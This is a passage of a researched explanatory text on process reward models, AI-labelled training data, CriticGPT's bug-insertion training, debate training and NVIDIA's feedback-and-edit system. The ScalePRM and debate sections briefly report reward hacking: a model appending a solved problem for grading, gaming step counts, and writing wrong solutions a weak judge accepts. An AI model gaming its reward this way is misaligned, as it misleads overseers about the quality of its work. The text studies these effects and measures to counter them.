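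The reward model trained on these labels gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies them to score the solution. A solution whose steps score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30 gets 0.29, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Training on step labels is called process supervision. For comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained a second reward model with outcome supervision, which uses only whether the final answer was right. Outcome labels don't require human labelers, so this model could learn from 100 solutions per problem, over ten times as many as in PRM800K.

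The researchers then had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process-supervised model's top-ranked solution was right on 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than majority voting (taking the most common final answer), and the process-supervised model's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each, the process-supervised model's top-ranked solution was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for majority voting.

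The comparison between the two kinds of supervision is now more useful than the 78.2% score, which is of historical interest. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 83.6% on the same kind of 500-problem test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a single attempt per problem.

### A reward model in place of the annotators

That comparison had two flaws. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, and most of those in PRM800K were wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. Outcome labels also count a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. A fair test would need several large sets of labels on the same solutions, and having people write them would have been far too expensive.

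Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large reward model as the annotator:

1. A small model, pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4, writes between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem.
2. The large reward model, which learned from the human labels, reads every solution and estimates the probability that each step is negative.
3. Any step with a probability above 20% counts as wrong. The threshold is this low because the large model leaned slightly towards approving steps.
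4. Small reward models train on identical solutions but with different labels. One gets the step labels up to the first error. Another gets a single label per solution, "correct" only if the large model accepts every step. A third gets a single label from checking the final answer.
5. Each small reward model picks the best of 500 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers check whether the final answer is right.

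Step labels gave better results at every training set size. Since the first two small models learned from the same annotator and the same solutions, the advantage must come from marking where the error is. The single labels from the large model were better than final-answer checks because the large model could reject solutions that had reached the right answer by luck.

This is an early instance of the recipe's second and third steps. People had labelled about six solutions per problem, and the reward model trained on their labels could label up to 200. The final test is also independent of the stand-in annotator, because it depends on the true final answers.

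Lightman and colleagues never trained a small reward model on the human labels, so it's unclear how much a developer loses by using the large reward model in place of human annotators. They do give examples of mistakes that the large model missed. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob then moves one back, and the task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways for them to exchange the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from. Small models trained on the large model's labels would learn to accept such steps.

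They also used the stand-in to test which solutions are worth labelling. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 more solutions to each. The researchers then selected a set for labelling, of which 80% were the wrong-answer solutions the model rated highest and 20% were the highest-rated of the rest. A solution that scores well but reaches a wrong answer must contain a step the model has misjudged. With simulated labels, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random choice. The researchers had chosen most of PRM800K on the same principle, over ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds. When they tried retraining the small model this way, the process was unstable and brought no improvement. Developers can also select whole comparisons for human labelling.

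### Step labels from rollouts

Having people label solution steps is expensive, so researchers looked for a way to label them automatically. In late 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues proposed in *Math-Shepherd* to judge a step by the final answers it leads to. A language model finishes the solution several times from that step, and a program compares the final answer of each continuation, called a rollout, with the known correct one.

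Suppose a model completes a solution from a given step eight times and reaches the right answer three times. The soft label for the step is 3/8. The hard label is 1, because Wang, Li and colleagues count a step as good if at least one rollout succeeds. With no successes, both labels would be 0.

Rollout labels worked well by the standards of the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on them raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while using an outcome-supervised reward model raised it to 31.3%.

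Rollouts measure the chance of success from a given point, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that each rollout succeeds only 10% of the time. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step then gets a label of 0. If the model notices and recovers from a wrong step in 10% of rollouts, that step has a 57% chance of getting a label of 1. Both steps have the same chance of getting each label, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this kind of recovery as a source of inflated labels and tries to correct for it.

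Rollouts also use a lot of computation. Running eight rollouts from every step takes about 22,000 tokens per solution, based on the figures for typical solutions in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A reasoning model that reads the solution once and critiques each step writes about 1,900. Some newer methods avoid repeated rollouts. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) derives step labels from a statistical measure of association and reports better results than with rollout labels on tests of step-level judgement.

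### Human, judge and rollout labels compared

In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team directly compared the three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on human labels from PRM800K, on labels from eight rollouts per step, and on labels from an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions.

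They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by approving or rejecting everything. They also ran a best-of-8 test, which checks only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer.

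| Source of step labels | Solutions | F1 on school problems (GSM8K) | F1 on olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average F1, four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, despite learning from less than a third as many solutions. Its advantage was greatest on hard problems, even though its training data, PRM800K, contains only MATH problems. The model trained on rollout labels did best on school problems and much worse on harder ones. On Omni-MATH, it recognised only 54% of correct solutions, against 86% for the model trained on human labels. This gap would be expected if rollouts from correct steps in hard problems often fail.

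Best-of-8 reverses the order, but this is weak evidence because the three scores are within one percentage point of each other and all are below the 66.2% that majority voting achieves. The test also penalizes accurate error detection. Solutions often reach the right answer through a flawed step, and a reward model that detects the flaw may not select a solution that the test would have counted as right. On ProcessBench cases of this kind, the model trained on PRM800K found the error 38% of the time. The same base model found only 4% when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the original Math-Shepherd rollout labels.

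They also found that optimising for best-of-N can produce a process reward model that mostly evaluates the final answer. Four of the open models they examined gave their lowest step score to the last step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

To address this, the researchers kept a solution only when the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data survived, and a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels were clearly better than soft ones. The best threshold for calling a step correct was one success in eight rollouts, and performance fell as the researchers raised it. If half of the rollouts had to succeed, the step with three successes would count as wrong.

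The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Neither automatic method could match human labels alone, but together they produced a model 17 points better than the one trained on PRM800K. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that automatically generated step labels can still fall short of human annotations or LLM judgements, but that filtering by agreement makes them more reliable.

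### AI labels that beat PRM800K

Later in 2025, two studies improved on PRM800K's results without using rollouts. Duan and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judge the steps of 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem. A model trained on these labels scored 67.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for the best model they list that was trained on PRM800K alone.

They also tried to use fewer AI labels. Their reward model has many small output layers on one shared base, and each layer makes its own prediction. If the average prediction for a step isn't confident enough, or the layers' predictions differ too much, QwQ-32B labels the solution. Otherwise the researchers leave it out of training. This filter matched the 67.3 score with half the labels. When they applied it to more than a million new solutions and labelled the 563,000 that remained, the score rose to 75.0.

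Rahman and colleagues removed the reference answers as well. Their system, ScalePRM, uses only 8,000 problems with eight solutions each. Qwen3-32B checks every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides whether each step is correct. The researchers then pick one of the 16 checks that matches the vote on every step and use it as a training example. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these examples scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 when Qwen3-32B checked each solution once.

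Giving the verifier the right answer produced a slightly worse model, at 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the verifier then relied on the final answer, approving flawed steps in solutions with correct answers and rejecting sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. Rollouts produce similar errors.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the AI labels. A single AI check agreed with them on 76% of steps, and a vote of 16 checks agreed on 89%. If the checks made independent mistakes and each was right 76% of the time, their vote would be right about 98% of the time. The researchers' own errors may explain some of the nine-point gap, but much of it probably comes from mistakes that most of the checks share.

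ScalePRM's reward models could also provide rewards for training a language model. With rewards from a version that writes out its reasons before judging each step, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on the true answers. With rewards from a version that gives only verdicts, the average reached 44.1%, even though that version scored higher on ProcessBench. How well a reward model finds errors on a benchmark therefore doesn't perfectly predict how useful it is in training.

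The language model also learned to exploit the reward. Without strict format rules, it appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the reward model graded that one instead. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, it split simple operations into many trivial steps. Under another reward formula, it put the whole solution into a single step.

### Does problem diversity explain the reversal?

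Duan and colleagues credit their result to the variety of problems in their dataset. PRM800K has many labels on only 12,000 problems, while their set has one solution to each of 100,000. Their explanation is plausible, because dozens of labels on one problem cover much of the same mathematics. But the two datasets also differ in the labeller and in the model that wrote the solutions, and diversity looks like a minor part of the explanation when the studies are compared.

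| Labels from | Problems | Model trained | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K), in Zhang and colleagues | 12,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, in Zhang and colleagues | probably over 100,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.5 |
| QwQ-32B, in Duan and colleagues | 100,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, 16 votes, in Rahman and colleagues | 8,000 | Qwen2.5-14B | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 16 votes, in Rahman and colleagues | 8,000 | Qwen2.5-14B | 65.1 |

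The estimate in the second row assumes that the Qwen team's 860,000 solutions came from six to eight attempts per problem, as in their main dataset. If so, their judge labelled a far more varied set of problems than PRM800K and still produced a model ten points worse, so variety did not make up for a weaker labeller. Duan and colleagues trained the same base model on a similar number of problems and gained about 21 points. The most obvious difference is the judge. Tested directly on ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B scores 61.2 and QwQ-32B scores 81.6.

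ScalePRM did well with fewer problems than PRM800K, so a large variety of problems isn't necessary either. This comparison is less controlled, because the model it trained was twice as large and wrote its judgements as text. Those differences may also explain why even the 14-billion-parameter verifier, which is no stronger than the model being trained, led to a score of 65.1.

The age of PRM800K's solutions could matter too. They all came from one early version of GPT-4, whereas ProcessBench uses solutions from 12 models, and a reward model may find errors less reliably in styles it wasn't trained on. None of this implies that the human labels were inaccurate. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a strong reasoning model relabel PRM800K's solutions, then training the same reward model on each set of labels, but none of these studies did so.

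We also should not expect the same reversal in prose, because Rahman and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, where a strong reasoning model can check a step by redoing the algebra. Whether a sentence about a shipyard belongs in an answer about the Titanic depends on what the reader wanted, which can't be settled by calculation.

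## OpenAI's code critic trained on inserted bugs

A feedback model can also help people notice errors they would otherwise miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers wrote critiques of the summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned language models to imitate them. One critique pointed out that a summary described a medieval kingdom without mentioning that it was in a video game. Labellers who were shown a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that people had written to be misleading, these labellers found the intended flaw 50% more often. The models also seemed to detect flaws that they left out of their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

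In June 2024 McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. It learned from people's ratings of critiques instead of only imitating human-written ones. CriticGPT quotes parts of an answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check.

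### From an inserted bug to a trained critic

The training data came mostly from a procedure that McAleese and colleagues call tampering:

1. A contractor takes a question from ChatGPT's training data, with an answer that is largely Python code, and edits the code to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times. If it finds the bug every time, the contractor should make the bug harder to find.
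4. The same contractor compares four critiques of the code, three from models and one made from their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentions the inserted bug, misses other serious problems, includes trivial complaints or invents faults, and they also give an overall rating.
5. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

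One contractor changed a function that made n separate empty lists so that it made n references to a single list. The result looks the same when printed, but adding an item to one list now adds it to all of them.

The paper's token counts imply that the data include about 7,300 answers with inserted bugs, each with a human description, and about 5,700 unmodified answers. Li and colleagues used more human critiques to train a judge, with 12,000 critiqued pairs. The bug descriptions were short, averaging 126 tokens, while the models' critiques of the same code averaged 310. People rated many more critiques than they wrote, since the data include about 45,000 model critiques.

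### Why an inserted bug is useful

Contractors took most of an hour to write a critique from scratch, and they could still miss the most serious problem. Someone who has just inserted a bug knows where it is and what it does, so they can check whether a critique mentions it by doing little more than reading the critique.

Contractors agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about its other qualities. On low-rated answers from ChatGPT's ordinary training data, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed more when the answer contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it. Inserting a bug also guarantees that the critic has something serious to find, whereas many ordinary answers contain no severe error.

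The contractor is certain only about the inserted bug. If a critique also complains about an obscure library function, the contractor still has to check whether the complaint is true. The data therefore provide much better ground truth about bugs the critique misses than about bugs it invents.

Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier comparisons produced a worse reward model. The result supports the tampering step, although GPT-4, rather than human evaluators, graded those critics.

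Inserted bugs would be less useful if the edits left obvious traces. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish tampered from untouched code, and small models did poorly. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so a model asked to explain what is wrong can find errors that a yes-or-no classifier misses.

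### How well the results carry over to natural bugs

To test the critic on natural errors, McAleese and colleagues used answers that ChatGPT's original raters had scored low and in which they had identified a clear problem. These bugs tended to be less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find, partly because a rater had already found each one. Neither test set represents the natural bugs that raters miss, where a critic could help most.

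Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The percentages below show how often they preferred the first critique to the second.

| Comparison | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | Over 80% | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | – | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against prompted ChatGPT | – | 62.7% |

CriticGPT's advantage over contractors was smaller on natural bugs but still clear, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 67%. Some of the drop is probably because the natural bugs were easier for people. Reinforcement learning also contributed by teaching CriticGPT to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

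Without a search step, CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than those of ChatGPT, which had received much more training. But CriticGPT found more natural bugs and made fewer false complaints than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. Training on inserted bugs therefore improves criticism of natural ones, even if the critic learns some habits that suit only inserted bugs.

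The last column also shows that CriticGPT beat contractors and prompted ChatGPT by almost the same margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that ChatGPT's critiques of natural bugs were about as good as the contractors', even though it hadn't been trained as a critic. A developer could therefore have obtained critiques of that quality without collecting any human feedback on critiques. Training on the inserted bugs and ratings produced CriticGPT's improvement over that level.

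Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though the researchers show the rates only in charts. The researchers attribute the contractors' poor results, in order of importance, to shorter reviews, gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could beat the models, but the contractors were representative of those who label data for ChatGPT.

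When contractors worked from CriticGPT's drafts, they deleted comments more often than they added them. The resulting critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those contractors wrote alone. So the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. OpenAI acknowledges in its public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented fault.

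### Trading completeness against invented faults

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues added a search that lets a developer adjust this balance without retraining the critic:

1. The critic has to begin by quoting part of the answer, and it writes four alternative critiques from there.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
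3. The critic has to extend each of the two with another quotation and comment, again in four ways. The search repeats this until it has run four rounds and produced 28 critiques.
4. The search chooses the critique with the highest value of

reward + b × number of quoted passages

where b is a bonus for each passage that the critique comments on. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 2.0, and one with five comments has a reward of 1.4. With b = 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With b = 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. The researchers tried four values, which gave an average of two, three, four or five comments, and used the setting with four for most of their results.

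The search also made ChatGPT's critiques more complete, but they still contained more invented faults than CriticGPT's. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best preference labels. To find out, they would have to collect separate labels and train a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

OpenAI later had to choose a balance for a code reviewer used by working programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, estimate the value of a comment as

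P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false one wastes another ten. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If a correct comment would save only ten minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. A critic should therefore need less confidence to report a security flaw than a style problem.

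Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and her colleagues describe it as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment. Their newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code, and programmers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. They tuned it to make fewer false complaints, even if it misses some bugs, because programmers stop using a reviewer that often wastes their time. They prefer to accept more false alarms in automatic checks during a coding model's training, so that the checks catch more errors. Labelling for RLHF lies between these two uses, since a person reads each critique but the resulting labels go into training.

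### Errors in answers that people had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged the reported problem real and serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

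The difference between 24% and 6% doesn't measure how much the critiques improved the contractors' judgement, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these were probably already worse than average. Some contractors may also have accepted false complaints. A fairer test would have had other contractors review the same answers without the critiques. Even so, the result suggests that a critic trained almost entirely on Python can flag many errors in other material for review. Reviewing answers in order of their critiques' reward scores, highest first, turned up problems more often and raised fewer invented ones.

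### Whether better critiques lead to better models

CriticGPT was meant to improve the labels that train other models, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether it does. They assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the model trained on their labels will write better code. But they also note that a critic may remove some human biases from the labels and introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases could make the trained model worse.

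The researchers ran one small test of label accuracy. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard competition problem passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had to generate many attempts at each problem to get solutions that people found hard to tell apart, while the critic wrote only one critique, without search, and could not spot the remaining bugs. The final version of CriticGPT, which used search, might have done better.

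Google DeepMind came closer to testing the whole chain in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker LLM judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version, and in the other it also saw a critique arguing that the solution was wrong. The same model wrote both solutions and critiques, and was trained with reinforcement learning to persuade the judge in each role.

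| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critiques | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answers | 77.3% |

The critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With critiques, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. This stability matters more in practice than the narrower gap, because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks.

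These gains depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining some faults properly. The trade-off between completeness and invented faults is thus even sharper when a model has an incentive to win the argument. The experiment is good evidence that critiques can improve training, but Kenton and colleagues studied only mathematics, and a person may not respond to critiques as this judge did.

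*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that the form of the help given to human raters matters. People checked sentences from Gemini's answers with help from a fact-checking model. When they saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In the best arrangement, people used this evidence to check only the sentences the model was least confident about, and overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone.

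As the raters gained experience, however, evidence alone stopped helping, and the more suggestive forms of help made them less accurate. CriticGPT's comments are suggestive, since each asserts that something is wrong. Contractors can run the code to check a comment, but OpenAI would need to keep measuring whether the critiques still improved labels as the contractors became more skilled.

### Training critics with fewer human critiques

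Newer methods mostly avoid human ratings by checking whether an answer improves when a model revises it using a critique. If it does, the critique was probably useful.

In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined critiques from four models and had GPT-4 remove the flawed comments. To train the reward model, they paired better and worse critiques and kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions. Their 7-billion-parameter critic scored 75.7 on the benchmark CriticBench, close to GPT-4's 78.8, without any human critiques in its training data. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) likewise rewards a critique according to how often the revised answers win.

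In code, tests can replace the preference judgements. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic on 18,820 programming problems with test cases. Learning to critique can also make a model better at programming. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed ordinary reinforcement learning on coding problems with rewards for correct critiques. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score to 59.0, 2.4 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques gave worse results than training only on coding.

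*ExecuCritic* (2026) also ties its critic's rewards to the results of running code. The method reduced all seven types of bug that the researchers tracked, and cut errors from misused imports and programming interfaces by 34%. They saw no reward hacking, and think that using real test results prevented it. But every training problem needs a test that a computer can run, so the method does not directly cover tasks such as writing documentation or reorganising working code.

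Inserting errors works without such a test, as long as a person can add a known error to a good answer. Someone who changes "700" to "1,500" in an account of the Titanic's survivors knows which figure is wrong and can easily check whether a critique mentions it. McAleese and colleagues chose tampering partly because they wanted a method for open-ended tasks like this, although they inserted errors only into code. For general conversation, NVIDIA instead trained its feedback model on people's written comments about unaltered answers.

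## NVIDIA's feedback model trained on written human comments

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released HelpSteer3, a large set of human comments on models' answers to everyday requests, along with a feedback model trained on those comments. Most of these requests have no single right answer, so the researchers judged the feedback model mainly by whether its comments led to better answers.

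### Collecting comments and edits

The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and two different models answered each one. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries wrote the comments, and those who handled code or science needed relevant qualifications. All annotators could search the web but not use language models, so the comments should reflect human judgement.

Annotators had to begin each comment by rating the answer on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", then explain the rating in two to ten sentences. They could look at both answers before finalising their comments, which discouraged them from judging minor faults harshly.

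Three to five people commented on each answer. Wang and colleagues filtered the comments by agreement, as they had for HelpSteer2-Preference. They kept the three with the closest ratings because an early check suggested that outliers were usually mistaken. This left 81,642 answers with comments.

A separate group of annotators then rewrote 14,461 of the answers to fix the faults and summarised their changes. A language model compared each summary with the comments, and the researchers removed any comment that the editor seemed to have ignored.

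Some editors disagreed with the comments and made changes of their own. One prompt was only "Tourism marriage", and the model had answered with an eight-point description of destination weddings. A commenter thought the point about "unique experiences" was too generic to include. The good edit deleted only that point. The bad edit also deleted a point about the local economy and added advice on paperwork and vendor prices.

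When the researchers examined such disagreements, they usually agreed with the commenters. Editors had a reason to overlook serious faults, because fixing them took more work. When annotators later redid a bad edit properly, the researchers kept both versions.

### Training the feedback and edit models

All the models in the system started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Training had four steps:

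1. The feedback model learns to imitate the human comments, given a prompt and an answer.
2. The edit model learns to reproduce the human edit, given the prompt, the original answer and the comments.
3. A reward model learns from pairs in which a good edit beats either a bad edit or the unchanged original. These pairs cover 3,274 answers.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the edit model to write edits that this reward model scores highly.

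The last two steps were necessary because, after the second step, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. Wang and colleagues think this happened because human editors keep most of the original text. A model that learns to predict an edit word by word can get most of the words right just by copying. Reinforcement learning eliminated these copies.

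To improve an answer, the feedback model writes ten comments on it. The system discards those that rate the answer perfect and passes up to three of the others to the edit model.

### Trained feedback compared with self-criticism

A developer could avoid this work by prompting a model to criticise and edit its own answers. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a strong NVIDIA model. Their main benchmark, Arena Hard, has 500 difficult user requests, more than half of them about code. Its score measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older GPT-4. They also used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which has 805 mostly simple requests.

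| Who comments | Who edits | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 |
| Same model, prompted | Same model, prompted | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 |
| Trained feedback model | Same model, prompted | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 |
| Trained feedback model | Trained edit model | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 |
| Trained feedback model | Edit model before reinforcement learning | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 |
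| Nobody | Edit model trained without comments | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 |

On Arena Hard, the fully trained system beat self-criticism by 2.4 points. The intervals overlap slightly, but if the errors are independent, this gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce. On the same assumption, the 2.0-point lead over the unedited answers is just within what chance would usually produce. Both results come from one training run and one benchmark, so they are weak evidence in any case.

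The order reverses on AlpacaEval, where self-criticism beat the fully trained system, though by less than the noise, and an edit model given no comments did best. Wang and colleagues suggest that only difficult requests need targeted comments. The two edit models trained without reinforcement learning fit this explanation, since the one with comments scored 1.9 points higher on Arena Hard and 3.0 points lower on AlpacaEval than the one without.

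The comments account for only part of the gain on Arena Hard. Replacing self-criticism with the trained feedback model added 0.8 points, and replacing the prompted editor with the trained one added another 1.6. The prompted editor had some basic problems, such as starting with "Here's the edited response:" or offering several versions. Human edits may have helped mostly by teaching the trained editor to avoid these problems.

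The system helped a weaker model much more. It raised Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8, far more than noise could explain. The feedback and edit models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger model. But Wang and colleagues report no self-criticism result for Llama 3.3, and its AlpacaEval score hardly changed.

Human comments were not enough to make a small model a good critic. Feedback and edit models with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, lowered the Nemotron model's Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 83.9.

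The large feedback model also had weaknesses. NVIDIA's documentation for the model (2025) includes a sample comment on the answer that the Earth is 93 million miles from the Sun. The comment rates this correct answer only "partially helpful" because it doesn't give the distance in astronomical units or mention the elliptical orbit, although the user asked only for the distance.

Many other comments described an answer without suggesting any improvement, so Wang and colleagues generated more comments and favoured those with words such as "however" and "lack". Increasing the number of useful comments per answer from about two to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0.

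### Using the system to write training data

Wang and colleagues got their highest scores by applying best-of-N to the edited answers, with a separate reward model choosing.

| Method | Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| One answer, no edits | 85.0 |
| Best of 16 answers, no edits | 88.5 |
| Best of 8 edited answers, 16 useful comments on each | 91.0 |
| The same, with a newer reward model choosing | 92.7 |

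The second and third methods generate about the same amount of text, and feedback and editing added 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for selection alone. The newer reward model, which NVIDIA (2025) had trained on 38,459 human preference pairs and not on the written comments, added the last 1.7 points. It might also have improved the best-of-16 result.

In-house human annotators compared this larger system's answers with single, unedited answers and gave usable judgements on 44 prompts. They preferred the system's answer on 16, the single answer on seven, and neither on 21. Most of the preferences were slight. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to seven would occur about 9% of the time.

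Wang and colleagues then had the system answer 22,644 prompts and fine-tuned models on its answers, so that the models could give better answers on their own. Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8.

Most of that 26-point gain probably has little to do with the human comments. The Nemotron model that drafted the answers already scored 85.0 through RLHF on the earlier HelpSteer2 data (Wang et al., 2024). Fine-tuning Llama on Nemotron's unedited answers might have produced much of the same gain. Sharma, Keh and colleagues had raised the same objection to AI preference labels.

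A better estimate comes from fine-tuning the Nemotron model on the same data, which raised its score by only 3.4 points, to 88.4. Even this gain combines the effects of comments, edits and selection. Separating them would have required fine-tuning another copy on the best of 16 unedited answers.

Ordinary RLHF can also produce gains of this size. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA raised a 49-billion-parameter model from 69.1 to 88.1 on Arena Hard using a reward model that gives only a single score. NVIDIA also used the feedback system to improve the answers to 20,000 prompts in the training data for its Llama-Nemotron models.

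### Turning comments into yes-or-no principles

Six months later the NVIDIA team found another use for the comments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, converted them into yes-or-no judgements about specific qualities, which they call principles. The conversion worked as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, reads a comment and lists the principles it applies. For each one, it quotes the relevant words and records whether the answer satisfies the principle: yes, no or partially.
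2. The researchers discard principles whose quotation doesn't match the comment, which removes 2.2%. Without the required quotations, the model often invented principles.
3. They discard the 13.8% marked "partially", because "partially" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. They also drop "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict.
4. They keep a principle only if the other annotators' comments on the same answer contain a similar one. A second model measures the similarity in meaning, so "accuracy" can match "correctness".

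In one example, a commenter praises a programming answer for following the user's requirements but wishes the code had an inline comment where "<=" had become "<". This feedback becomes a yes for following the requirements and a no for including inline comments.

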